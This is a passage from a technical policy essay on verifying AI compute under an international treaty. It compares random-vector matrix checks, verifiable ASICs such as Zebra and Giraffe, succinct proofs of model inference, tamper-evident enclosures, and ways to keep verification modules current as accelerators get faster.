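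There is less evidence about training. Baker and colleagues point to 2023 experiments in which random hardware variation was small compared with the signs of cheating. They also note that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model on fully deterministic infrastructure, which suggests that large training runs can be repeated exactly.

A mature-node module that recomputed results would be different hardware from the accelerator it was checking, so it would have to imitate the accelerator's rounding. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* reports that Hawkeye, a 2026 system for bit-for-bit reproduction, is about ten times slower than normal execution. That slowdown would be acceptable for a small sample, since re-running 0.1% of the work would need a trusted cluster about 1% as large as the operator's.

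The simplest remedy Baker and colleagues propose is to run models with integers, which give the same sum in whatever order they are added. A 28 nm checker built like the TPU could then match the accelerator's results exactly, if both handled division and overflow in the same way. Developers already convert many models to integers to make inference cheaper, but they don't usually use integers for training.

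## The case for having the accelerator prove its results

A slow module can re-run only a tiny part of an accelerator's work, but checking an answer can be far easier than producing it, especially if the accelerator also supplies a proof. *Verifying computations without reexecuting them* (Walfish and Blumberg) traces this idea to a 1991 paper on how one reliable PC could monitor many supercomputers.

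A proof would remove much of the need to trust the accelerator, because a false result would almost never come with a proof that passes. The accelerator is the prover and the module is the verifier.

### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

Most of the arithmetic in a large model is matrix multiplication, for which Freivalds published a simple check in 1977. Suppose the accelerator claims that the product of two n × n matrices, A and B, is C. The module picks a random vector r and tests whether

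A(Br) = Cr

This check takes three matrix-vector multiplications, or 3n² operations, while computing AB in the ordinary way takes n³. For n = 8,192, the check needs about 2,700 times fewer operations.

A correct product always passes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives an argument for why a false one usually fails when each entry of r is 0 or 1. If C is wrong, AB − C has a nonzero entry in some column. Switching the matching entry of r between 0 and 1 changes (AB − C)r, so at most one of the two choices lets the error pass. The check therefore misses a false product at most half the time, and using 20 independent vectors reduces that limit to about one in a million.

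Drawing the entries of r from a larger range makes the check less likely to miss a false product. *Maverick* (2026) gives the chance of a miss as at most 1/|F|, where |F| is the number of values in a finite field F, such as the integers modulo a prime. With a 31-bit prime, a check using one vector misses a false product at most about once in two billion tries.

As with random samples, the module must choose the vector r only after the accelerator has committed to its result. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a module that freezes the inputs and the claimed product before it draws r.

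The link limits the module more than its arithmetic does. At one byte per number, the three matrices take 201 MB, which a 10 Gb/s link delivers in 0.16 seconds. An accelerator doing 10¹⁵ operations a second computes the product in 1.1 ms, so the module can check about one product in 146. Thirteen multiply-and-add circuits at 100 MHz could keep up with the link. The vectors r and Br take 32 KiB each, so they would fit in the 80 KiB of memory estimated for a 180 nm module.

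The exact sum of 8,192 products of one-byte numbers needs about four bytes. Reading C in that form doubles the data, so the module can check only one matrix product in 293. A 28 nm module with eight 25 Gb/s lanes could check one in 15. If the same module instead recomputed patches of a matrix product, it could cover only 0.07% of the work, although that estimate assumed a faster accelerator and 16-bit numbers.

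Data movement slows the check even on fast hardware. For n = 16,384, ten checks take only 0.2% as many operations as the multiplication. But *Kernel Contracts* (2026) tested three kinds of chip, including the H100, and found that ten checks run one after another took 3–12% as long as the multiplication at this size and above.

*Maverick* also points out that Freivalds' check saves no computation when the accelerator multiplies a matrix by a single vector. A model generating text for one user mostly does this kind of multiplication. Servers usually process many requests together, and the check then reduces the computation needed for verification by a factor roughly equal to the number of requests in the batch.

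### A slow chip that checks a fast one

A model chains together thousands of operations, and checking each product separately means reading every intermediate result. In *Verifiable ASICs*, Wahby, Howald and colleagues (2016) proposed a way to check a whole chain. (An ASIC is a chip designed for one purpose.) A trusted chip made on an old process checks proofs from an untrusted chip made on an advanced one, much like a treaty module beside an accelerator. They worried that a factory might hide malicious circuits in a chip, and they counted only five nations with top-end factories.

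At the time, a prover did at least 100,000 times as much work as the computation it was proving. Wahby and colleagues argued that a newer manufacturing process could make up for this, because a chip's area shrinks with the square of its feature size and its energy use with the cube. Going from 350 nm to 7 nm makes features 50 times smaller, which would cut the energy per operation by a factor of 125,000.

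The Zebra system works on an arithmetic circuit, a computation written as additions and multiplications in a finite field. The operations, called gates, form layers, and each layer uses only the results of the previous one. The protocol works backward from the output.

1. The fast chip computes the output y from the input x and sends it to the module.
2. The module combines all the values in y into one number, using random weights.
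3. If y is correct, this number equals a large sum over the values in the previous layer. The two chips use a procedure called sumcheck to reduce the claim about that sum to a claim about one random combination of the layer's values.
4. They repeat this for each layer until the remaining claim concerns only x, which the module has and can check itself.

A small example shows how sumcheck works. Let f(a, b) = 1 + 2a + b, and suppose the prover claims that the four values of f with a and b equal to 0 or 1 add up to 10. The prover first adds f over b = 0 and b = 1 and sends the result, 3 + 4a. The verifier checks that this gives 3 at a = 0 and 7 at a = 1, which add up to 10. It then picks a random value, say a = 5, where the formula gives 23. The prover sends f(5, b) = 11 + b, and the verifier checks that the values at b = 0 and b = 1, which are 11 and 12, add up to 23. Finally, the verifier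 picks b = 9 and computes f(5, 9) = 20 itself, which matches 11 + 9.

A prover who claimed a total of 11 would have to send a different line in place of 3 + 4a. Two different lines cross at most once, so a value of a picked at random from a large field would almost always reveal the difference. The protocol takes one round per variable, so a sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds.

For a circuit with d layers of G gates each, the module's work grows in proportion to

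d log G + |x| + |y|

where |x| and |y| are the numbers of values in the input and output, and the logarithm is base 2. Computer scientists write this as O(d log G + |x| + |y|), which leaves out constant factors. Running the circuit directly takes d × G operations. The chance that the module accepts a wrong output is less than

(log |y| + 5d log G) / |F|

with log |y| rounded up. For 20 layers of 16,384 gates and a 61-bit prime, this is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. The bound holds no matter how much computing power the prover has.

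Constant factors limit the savings for circuits of this size. Wahby and colleagues estimate that the module does 7d log G + 6G multiplications, or about 100,000 in this example. Running the circuit directly would take 164,000 if half the gates are multiplications, so the module saves less than 40%. Almost all of its multiplications are for handling the input and output. Each extra layer adds only 98, compared with 8,192 for direct execution, so the module saves much more on deep circuits.

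### Zebra and Giraffe in numbers

Wahby and colleagues compared a version of Zebra that pairs a 350 nm verifier with a 7 nm prover to a 350 nm chip that did the whole computation itself. They limited each chip to 200 mm² and Zebra's total power to 150 W. Zebra's figures include both of its chips. The results come from chip-design software, simulations and a cost model, not from fabricated chips.

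One test was the number theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that works in a finite field. Zebra was competitive with direct execution for 1,024 points and 2 to 3 times better for larger transforms. Zebra was also about 2 times better at several hundred parallel multiplications on Curve25519, an elliptic curve common in cryptography. The advantage was clearer in energy than in chip area for a given throughput. The old chip still used most of the energy. Its arithmetic took 17,000 microjoules for an 8,192-point transform, compared with 150 for the prover's.

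These results apply more to a 180 nm module than to a 28 nm one, because the tests used trusted processes from 180 nm to 500 nm. By the same cube rule, moving from 180 nm to 3 nm would cut energy per operation 216,000-fold, but moving from 28 nm would cut it only about 800-fold. Node names also exaggerate how much recent chips have shrunk. For a treaty, however, the states need only a module that keeps up and proofs that the operator can afford. The two chips together do not have to beat direct execution on the old one, since nobody would train a large model on a 180 nm chip.

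Before each run, the module needs new random challenges and some values calculated from them and the circuit's wiring. Preparing these takes about as much work as the computation itself. Zebra leaves this work out of its accounting and relies on a trusted party to do it and deliver the data on encrypted hard drives. At 10,000 runs a second and 10 KB per run, a 10 TB drive would last about a day. Under a treaty, both states would have to trust whoever prepared the drives, because an operator who knew the challenges in advance could forge proofs.

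The use of finite fields is another limit, because comparisons, bitwise operations and ordinary fixed-width integer arithmetic require very large circuits. Matrix products translate well, but neural networks also round numbers and apply functions such as "replace negative values with zero", which need these larger circuits.

*Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017) called Zebra's hard-drive assumption "preposterous" and presented a successor, Giraffe. Giraffe's module does the preparation itself and spreads that work over many copies of the same computation, each with different inputs. It breaks even on energy at about 30 copies and is about 3 to 5 times better than direct execution overall. It can also handle computations about 500 times larger than Zebra can, up to roughly 100 million gates.

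Proving identical copies of a computation suits neural networks, which apply the same layers to many tokens, but Giraffe's circuits are still far too small. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 10¹³ multiply-and-add steps to process 2,048 tokens, 100,000 times as many operations as Giraffe's largest circuit. Giraffe also still needs a large gap between the two chips' manufacturing processes.

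### Reducing what the module reads

In both systems, the module reads the whole input, which for a neural network includes the weights. At one byte each, 32 billion weights would take 26 seconds to arrive at 10 Gb/s. Commitments avoid this transfer. A commitment fixes a large set of data, as a digest does, but it also lets the prover later prove statements about the data, such as the value of a random combination of all the weights.

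One type of commitment applies an error-correcting code to the data and then builds a hash tree over the result. The code spreads each weight over many positions, so changing one weight changes a large share of the tree's pieces. A few random checks can then detect a change that they would almost certainly miss in an ordinary hash tree.

A verifier can check a matrix product without reading the matrices by combining sumcheck with commitments. Each entry in the product of two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, A and B, is a sum of 8,192 terms, so 13 rounds of sumcheck reduce a claim about the product to one claim about a combination of A's values and one about a combination of B's. The prover then proves both claims against the commitments. *Range-Arithmetic* (2025) uses this approach. For functions that are hard to express as arithmetic, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in an agreed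 table.

The module doesn't have to take part in every round, because the prover can derive the challenges by applying a hash function, whose output it can't predict or control, to its earlier messages. The proof is then a single message, called a succinct proof because it is short and quick to check.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a 183 kB proof that zkLLM, a 2024 system, produced for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. The proof would cross a 10 Gb/s link in 0.15 ms and a 50 kB/s management bus in under four seconds. In *zkPHIRE*, Daftardar, Mo and colleagues (2025) designed a prover chip whose proofs take only 4–5 KB, slightly more than an ML-DSA-65 signature.

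Short proofs can still take a lot of arithmetic to check. The zkLLM proof took 2.36 seconds to verify on modern hardware. A simple 100 MHz processor might take several hundred times as long, which would be more than ten minutes, although dedicated circuits could shorten this greatly.

The type of commitment also affects proof size and verification time. Xia and colleagues proved one block of a language model with both elliptic-curve and hash-based commitments. The hash-based version increased the proof from about 0.9 MB to 6.6 MB but cut verification from about 6 seconds to 2.4, though the two versions also used different finite fields. The faster verification is worth the larger proof for a module with a 10 Gb/s link, which could receive 6.6 MB in about 5 ms. Hash-based commitments, unlike elliptic-curve ones, should also withstand quantum computers.

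Some succinct proofs are also zero-knowledge, which means they reveal nothing about the weights beyond the claim itself. A module that checks such a proof never receives the weights, so it can't leak them even if it is compromised. Freivalds' check doesn't offer this protection, because the module has to read the matrices. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes that a commitment alone is not enough to run that check on secret weights.

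### Proving costs in 2025 and 2026

Proving has become much cheaper very quickly, as the table shows for language models generating or processing text.

| System | Model and hardware | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|
| ZKTorch (2025) | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 2,646 seconds |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters, one A100 | 0.39 seconds |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 0.27 billion parameters, CPU server | 0.70 seconds |
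| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters, one H100 | 0.019 seconds |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters, one GPU | 0.015–0.024 seconds |

*DiFR* gives the ZKTorch figure, and Xia and colleagues list the next three systems. The last row is calculated from *Sable* (2026), which reports 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter per token. Sable takes 40 to 64 times less time than zkLLM, partly because it ran on a faster GPU. The two systems also prove different things, and Sable, unlike zkLLM, doesn't hide the weights. But hiding the weights no longer has to be slow. *Sable* cites FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system that needs 0.56 picoseconds per token for each parameter the model actually uses.

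Proving still takes far longer than running the model. An accelerator that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second runs a model in about 0.005 picoseconds per parameter per token, so Sable takes roughly 100 to 150 times as long to prove the result. An operator who proved everything would need more than 100 accelerators generating proofs for each one doing useful work. Proving a random 0.1% of the work would take 10–15% as much hardware as the useful work.

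Re-running the same sample takes only 0.1% as much hardware as proving it, but both states have to trust the machines that re-run it. A proof can come from the operator's own machines or from a dedicated chip by any maker, because a dishonest prover gains nothing. Dedicated chips could further reduce the hardware needed for proofs. Daftardar and colleagues estimate that their design would be 1,486 times faster than a CPU, but it handles only up to about a billion constraints, which is small compared with 10¹³ multiply-and-add steps. Xia and colleagues found that only three of the 20 hardware designs they reviewed had been tested on neural networks, all of them for images.

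The sampling can also take place within a single computation. In *Seal, Then Sample*, the auditor picks random chunks of a model's work, and the operator proves those chunks along with the input and output. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that needs less computation. The accelerator commits to all its intermediate values, then reveals the values and weights along a path through the network so that the verifier can check them. Committing took 5.8 ms, compared with 388 seconds to produce the zkLLM proof. Checking the revealed data took 12 ms. The data came to 3.4 MB, which a module with a 10 Gb/s link could receive in under 3 ms. Because the path is a random sample, the check could miss an error elsewhere in the network.

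Training is much harder to prove than inference, because each step adds a backward pass and a weight update. *VeriLoRA* (2025) took 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step of fine-tuning on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, even though only a small set of added weights changed. When Xia and colleagues ran the same system on a 7-billion-parameter model, proving a step took 5,000 to 11,000 times as long as running it. At that ratio, proving even one step in a thousand would take 5 to 11 times as long as the training.

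*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this overhead by proving a property of the finished model, such as its performance on inputs an auditor chooses. Xia and colleagues list a proving time of 131 seconds for the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens. Such a proof could be used to check a test score under a treaty, but it would not help enforce a limit on training operations, because it doesn't show how the developer produced the weights.

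The verifier's software can also undermine a sound protocol. While testing speed improvements to zkLLM, Xia and colleagues found that proofs in their modified version still passed after they changed the weights, because the code didn't tie the weight values to the claim. The states would therefore have to agree on exactly what each proof covers and inspect both the chip and the code that checks the proof.

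### Rounding

These proofs use exact arithmetic in a finite field. The floating-point rounding that makes honest re-runs differ can therefore also make an honestly computed matrix product fail Freivalds' check by a small amount. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) suggests accepting differences below a small tolerance. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) sets the tolerance by measuring honest runs on a GPU.

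A tolerance lets an operator make small deliberate changes undetected. The check would probably catch an operator who skipped the multiplication or used a very different model, but it might miss a few bits of data hidden in the low digits of the results. Coarser number formats also need a wider tolerance. The tests in *Kernel Contracts* used 32-bit numbers, while developers usually train large models in the 16-bit format BF16.

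The provers that Xia and colleagues measured avoid the tolerance by converting a model to integers or similar fixed-point numbers before proving anything. The proof covers the converted model, which may give slightly different answers from the floating-point version that users receive. Developers could close this gap by serving users the converted model. Xia and colleagues cite evidence that 12-bit integers closely preserve the output of small language models, but they list accuracy in training as an open question.

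*Sable* takes the strictest approach and fixes every rounding step in the computation it proves, so only one output is correct. An accelerator would have to follow the same rounding rules for its ordinary results to match.

### What else the accelerator ran

A valid proof shows that a declared computation gives a certain result, but not which chip did the work, when, or what else that chip was doing. An operator could prove permitted work on a few machines while the rest of the data center trained a forbidden model. The module could require each proof to include a fresh random challenge, and inspectors could compare the proved output with the traffic that left the building. These steps would tie the proof to a time and a real output, but finding undeclared work would still require accounting for chip-hours and power.

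Proofs are also weak evidence of how much computing the declared work required. *Seal, Then Sample* states that even proofs covering every chunk don't measure the physical computation performed. Xia and colleagues describe a 2026 attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider chooses weights that make a large model equivalent to a much smaller one. The proof still passes, because the large model would give the same output. Inspectors who estimated chip-hours from the model's declared size would then allow too many, and the operator could use the excess for hidden work.

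Generating proofs could also help hide undeclared computation. If proofs used 10% of a data center's capacity and inspectors overestimated that share by a fifth, about 2% of the capacity could go to undeclared work. Running the proofs on separate machines, with little bandwidth to the rest of the data center, would make that capacity harder to misuse for training.

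## What decides between these designs

The choice of design depends on whether the states can trust the data a module receives, what their treaty limits, and how quickly faster accelerators make the module obsolete.

### Believing data the module does not carry

A digital signature shows which device signed a message and that nobody has changed the message since, but not that the message was true. If an accelerator drawing 1,000 W sends a module a reading of 100 W, the module will sign the false reading and the signature will be valid.

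False data can enter at the thing being measured, at the sensor, or between the sensor and the module. Different protections cover different ones of these points.

| Protection | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor with its own signing key | Changes to the readings on their way to the module | A false signal reaching the sensor |
| A tamper-evident enclosure | Unnoticed changes to anything inside | Changes outside the enclosure |
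| Independent measurements that have to agree | Reliance on any single false reading | Cheating that affects none of the measurements, or all of them at once |

Signing readings at the sensor adds little data. A sensor that takes 250,000 16-bit samples a second produces 500 KB of data each second, and one ML-DSA-65 signature for each second of readings adds less than 1% to that. The same approach is harder for data from inside the accelerator, such as weights and kernel logs, because someone could falsify it on the way to the module. Petrie and Aarne warn of this for both management cards and PCIe reads. The accelerator could sign the data at the source, but then trust in the data would depend on the accelerator's own security features.

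Baker and colleagues think that features built into AI chips could eventually let inspectors check claims with the smallest margin of error. The main such feature is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that shields a program from the rest of the machine and can sign a statement of what software it loaded.

The record so far is less encouraging. Petrie and Aarne note that security competes with other priorities in high-performance processors. Researchers sometimes find serious weaknesses in TEEs that an attacker could exploit without tampering with the chip. In 2025, researchers disclosed two practical attacks that require physical access. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), both depend on how current processors encrypt memory, and fixing the problem requires new hardware.

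*TEE Anchor* adds that a well-guarded data center offers some protection, because these attacks require access to the machine. That helps a cloud company's customers but not treaty inspectors, because the operator they suspect is the one guarding the building. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting to the properties of generative models, assumes that the processor works correctly and excludes physical attacks, which a treaty has to address. Petrie and Aarne still see a use for TEEs in domestic regulation, where a large effort to break them would be hard to hide, and as a stopgap between states.

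An enclosure protects a reading only if it contains the point of measurement. Sealing a small module in a box is easy, but if the current sensor is outside, the operator can tamper with it without opening the box. To protect readings from inside the accelerator, the enclosure has to contain the accelerator too and let out its heat, which is up to 1,200 W for NVIDIA's B200.

Petrie and Aarne compare several kinds of enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors whether someone has opened it, which is enough for checking past work. Another kind derives its secret key from physical properties of its walls, so breaking in destroys the key and the module can no longer sign. It needs no battery, but deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors that run constantly and can erase the keys or disable the accelerator within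 milliseconds. A treaty needs this faster response if it must guarantee future behavior, because a broken seal won't stop a state that has decided to break the agreement openly.

Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but they can't estimate what it would cost per device. Defeating thousands of seals in one data center without anyone noticing would be much harder than defeating one. When they wrote, four devices on the market had the top physical-security rating under FIPS 140, a US standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though someone had broken an older IBM model.

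Sealed hardware also needs repairs. Cankaya and colleagues use Meta's records from training Llama 3 to estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a sealed box with one GPU would run for 5.7 years on average before a failure, but a sealed rack of 72 would have a failure about once a month, and a site with 200,000 GPUs would have 96 a day. A restart or a spare GPU inside the enclosure would fix some of these failures. For the rest, inspectors would have to watch the repair and reseal the enclosure, and frequent repairs would give a cheat more opportunities to tamper.

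Comparing independent measurements reduces reliance on any one device. If three checks each miss a particular lie 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if all three readings pass through the operator's software, one change to that software could falsify them all, and three checks would be little better than one.

Agreement between measurements also proves only what they all measure. If an operator deleted a large training run from the kernel log, comparing the log with an independent power meter would expose it, because the meter would still record the electricity the run used. A small run could fall within the meter's margin of error, and the comparison would not show which data the declared work used. Baker and colleagues also want evidence that doesn't depend on electronics. Three of their six verification layers rely on people: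 whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

A module beside the data path is therefore easiest to justify when it takes its own measurements and is sealed in the same enclosure as its sensor. For digests of weights or logs, there is a stronger case for an Interlock, re-running or proofs, because these rely less on what the accelerator reports about itself.

A red-team exercise could show how large the difference is. The attackers would get everything an operator would have, including the module's design, spare units and months of time. The most useful result would be the cost of making each additional module sign false data without detection. If that cost exceeded the price of buying and hiding another accelerator, a cheater would have little reason to attack the modules. If one software change could make every module in a data center sign false data, the states would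 need a design that relies less on the operator's equipment.

### The least data for each rule

A treaty can limit how much computing a state does or what the computing is for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that limits on quantity can apply to total operations or to operations per second. A limit on the operations per second that a state's accelerators could perform needs no module, since inspectors can count the accelerators and multiply by their rated speed, but other rules need more than this calculation.

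| Rule | Least data required | Size | How the states could come to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on chip-hours | Whether each accelerator is on, once a minute | 180 bytes a day per accelerator | A current sensor in a sealed enclosure |
| Limit on cluster size | The ID of every accelerator that exchanges data with the others | 1.6 MB for 100,000 accelerators | Control of the encryption keys, or monitoring of every network port |
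| Limit on the operations used to train one model | A count for each accelerator, and a record of which counts belong to the same model | 2.8 MB for 100,000 accelerators | Reliable counts, and an Interlock that attaches them to the data |
| Inference only | The amount of data entering and leaving each group of accelerators | A few bytes a second | A bandwidth cap on every exit from the group |
| Approved training data only | A digest of each batch of data that enters | 32 bytes per batch | A module that hashes the data at the only entrance, and a re-run or proof showing that training used it |

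The sizes are calculated using 16 bytes for an ID and 12 for a count, as in Petrie and Aarne's tally. They are all small enough for a mature-node module. The rules differ much more in the last column, because a short answer can still depend on a lot of data that someone has to check.

The rule on training data is fairly easy for a slow module to check because text needs little bandwidth. A training set of 15 trillion tokens, about the amount Meta used for Llama 3.1, takes up 60 TB at four bytes per token, which averages 56 Mb/s over a 100-day training run. A 180 nm hash circuit can handle 4.4 Gb/s, so a module at the cluster's entrance could hash all of the data and compare the digests with an approved list. This works only if the data is mostly text and can't enter any other way. The module also couldn't detect training on text that the accelerators generated themselves.

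Distinguishing training from inference is more contentious. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates power monitoring and workload classification as deployable now. Scher and Thiergart think classifying workloads from outside measurements such as power would probably be difficult against a state, though temporary access to the code would help by providing correctly labeled examples. They find bandwidth limits more promising, partly because these require no access to code. The two judgments are compatible if a classifier can work well on ordinary customers and still fail against a government with months to disguise its work.

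The best argument for limiting quantities is readiness. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, counting operations on the chip, attesting to workloads and proving how a developer trained a model still need research and development, unlike power monitoring. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly think states could not verify rules on data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would combine narrow-purpose verification hardware with a data center that both sides have verified.

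The argument for checking content is that treaty rules often concern something other than quantities. Baker and colleagues observe that, whatever the exact rule, much of verification is identifying which models, data and code a developer used. If a treaty required safety tests before a model's release, for example, even a perfect count of chip-hours would be almost useless for checking compliance.

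Quantity checks also get weaker as the limit gets lower. Suppose inspectors can account for 99% of the chip-hours in a data center with 100,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, the remaining 1% could do about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. That gap is tolerable if the treaty limits one training run to 10²⁶ operations, but not if the limit is 10²⁴. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴ operations, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.9% of the chip-hours.

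Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitoring known accelerators does not fundamentally get harder as the limit falls, because inspectors monitor each chip individually. Their argument is persuasive for checks on what each chip is running and for their last resort of shutting down the whole facility. It is less so for accounting by totals, because the error there is a share of the data center's capacity and does not shrink with the limit.

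The states would probably combine the two approaches. Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, five limit bandwidth or latency, four use monitoring devices outside the chip, and three re-run declared work. A module that counts chip-hours could show how much computing is unexplained, and a trusted cluster could check samples of the rest.

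Drafters could test a rule before adopting it. Petrie and Aarne call for a collection of compliant and noncompliant workloads for developing classifiers. For each permitted workload, engineers could build a forbidden one that looked as similar as possible in the data the rule would give inspectors. If inspectors couldn't tell the two apart, the rule would need more data or a looser limit.

### Keeping up with new accelerators

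The bandwidth of NVIDIA's leading accelerators has grown three- to six-fold in four years.

| Route, per GPU | H100 (2022) | Blackwell Ultra (2025) | Rubin (2026) | Growth from H100 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 3.3 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 5.8 times |
| NVLink, both directions | 0.9 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 3 TB/s | 3.3 times |
| Network, both directions | 0.1 TB/s | 0.2 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s | 4.5 times |

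All of these figures are peak ratings. The H100's memory and NVLink figures come from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, the Blackwell Ultra figures from StorageReview and the Rubin figures from NVIDIA. The H100's network figure is based on the usual arrangement of one 400 Gb/s NIC per GPU.

At these rates, HBM bandwidth doubles about every 1.6 years, network bandwidth every 1.8 and NVLink bandwidth every 2.3. Epoch AI, a research group, found slower growth across 47 accelerators released up to 2023, with memory bandwidth doubling about every four years. The comparison is imperfect because the table follows only one company's best products, and a Rubin GPU has two large processor dies while the H100 has one.

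This growth would most affect an Interlock that carries all the traffic. A 28 nm version needs 144 lanes for a Rubin GPU. If network bandwidth kept growing at the recent rate, it would need about 580 lanes in 3.7 years and 2,800 in 7.9 years. The recent rate may not last, but even doubling every four years would nearly quadruple the load in 7.9 years.

Many other tasks barely change when accelerators get faster.

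| Task for one module | What the load grows with | Change from H100 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt or hash all network traffic | Network bandwidth | 4.5 times |
| Copy 0.1% of NVLink traffic | NVLink bandwidth | 3.3 times |
| Read all of an accelerator's memory | Memory capacity | 3.6 times |
| Log every kernel | Kernels launched per second | Depends on the software |
| Exchange session keys, or store a tally for each accelerator | Number of accelerators in the cluster | None for a cluster of the same size |
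| Measure power, count clock cycles, or sign a report every hour | Elapsed time | None |

Designers can sometimes move a task to a row where the load grows more slowly. For example, a module could copy a fixed number of blocks per second instead of a fixed share of the traffic, because the chance of catching a cheat depends mainly on the number of random checks. The module's load would then stay the same as traffic grows, but the load on the circuit that extracts the blocks would still grow.

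The number of accelerators has been growing faster than the speed of each one. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 has reached 70 million TB/s and is growing 4.1-fold a year. Bandwidth per GPU grew about 1.55-fold a year between the H100 and Rubin, so the number of chips would be growing roughly 2.6-fold a year. If each module measures only its own accelerator, more chips require more modules but don't add work for each one.

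Growth in cluster size affects cluster-wide tasks more. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that training compute grew mainly because developers built larger machines, which now have more than 100,000 chips. At 5 ms per key, encrypting a session key for each of 100,000 peers would take about eight minutes, and doing so for a million would take 83 minutes.

### Replacing modules or waiting for new chips

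An accelerator's rated bandwidth doesn't increase after it leaves the factory, so a module that can keep up with the accelerator when installed will usually keep up for the accelerator's whole life. But the next generation of accelerators may need a faster module design.

Building the monitoring circuits into accelerators would avoid this mismatch but take years. Petrie and Aarne's estimates for redesigning accelerators and displacing older ones add up to 3.7 to 7.9 years, so a chipmaker that started in December 2026 would finish between 2030 and 2034. If growth in computing slowed, the old chips would stay useful for longer.

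The wait could be even longer under a treaty with a fixed limit. Enough accelerators too old for the most advanced models could together still break a limit of 10²⁴ operations. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that the computing needed for dangerous capabilities may fall over time. The states would therefore have to monitor or dismantle old accelerators even after every new one had built-in circuits.

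Replacing modules looks feasible by comparison. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If each had its own module and a swap took ten minutes, replacing them all would take about 1,700 person-years, not counting inspectors' time. If each module used 25 mm² of silicon, making them would take roughly 18,000 wafers of the 200 mm size common at 180 nm, about a month's output for a large plant. According to 박, NVIDIA ships 72,000 Rubin GPUs each month. Modules for those would take fewer than 70 wafers a month.

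The total cost might also be acceptable. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers could tolerate a 5% cost increase if regulation required it, and 20% with strong support from leaders. If each generation of modules added 1–2% to the cost of an accelerator, fitting three generations over 7.9 years would add 3–6%.

Inspection seems to be a much bigger constraint than manufacturing. Each new design gives a hostile designer or factory another chance to plant a weakness, and Cankaya and colleagues note that several kinds of hardware sabotage can't be patched after installation. NVIDIA released Blackwell Ultra and Rubin about a year apart, so if every generation required a new module, rival states would have to agree on and inspect a new chip each year.

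Software updates can avoid some of these replacements. Petrie and Aarne propose that a module accept an update only if enough of the treaty's parties sign it. A change to one setting within an agreed range might need a simple majority, while a new version of the whole system might need a supermajority. An update could lower a limit or improve a classifier, but it couldn't add lanes or repair a flaw in the silicon.

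These considerations favor slow modules for tasks that grow with time, and faster commercial hardware controlled by a slow module for tasks that grow with bandwidth. Engineers could check this by connecting the same unmodified module to a Blackwell Ultra system and then to a Rubin system running the same workloads. They would record how much evidence the module missed and how much of the design they had to change. If only the connector and some software had to change, inspectors could approve the chip once and use it for several generations of accelerators.
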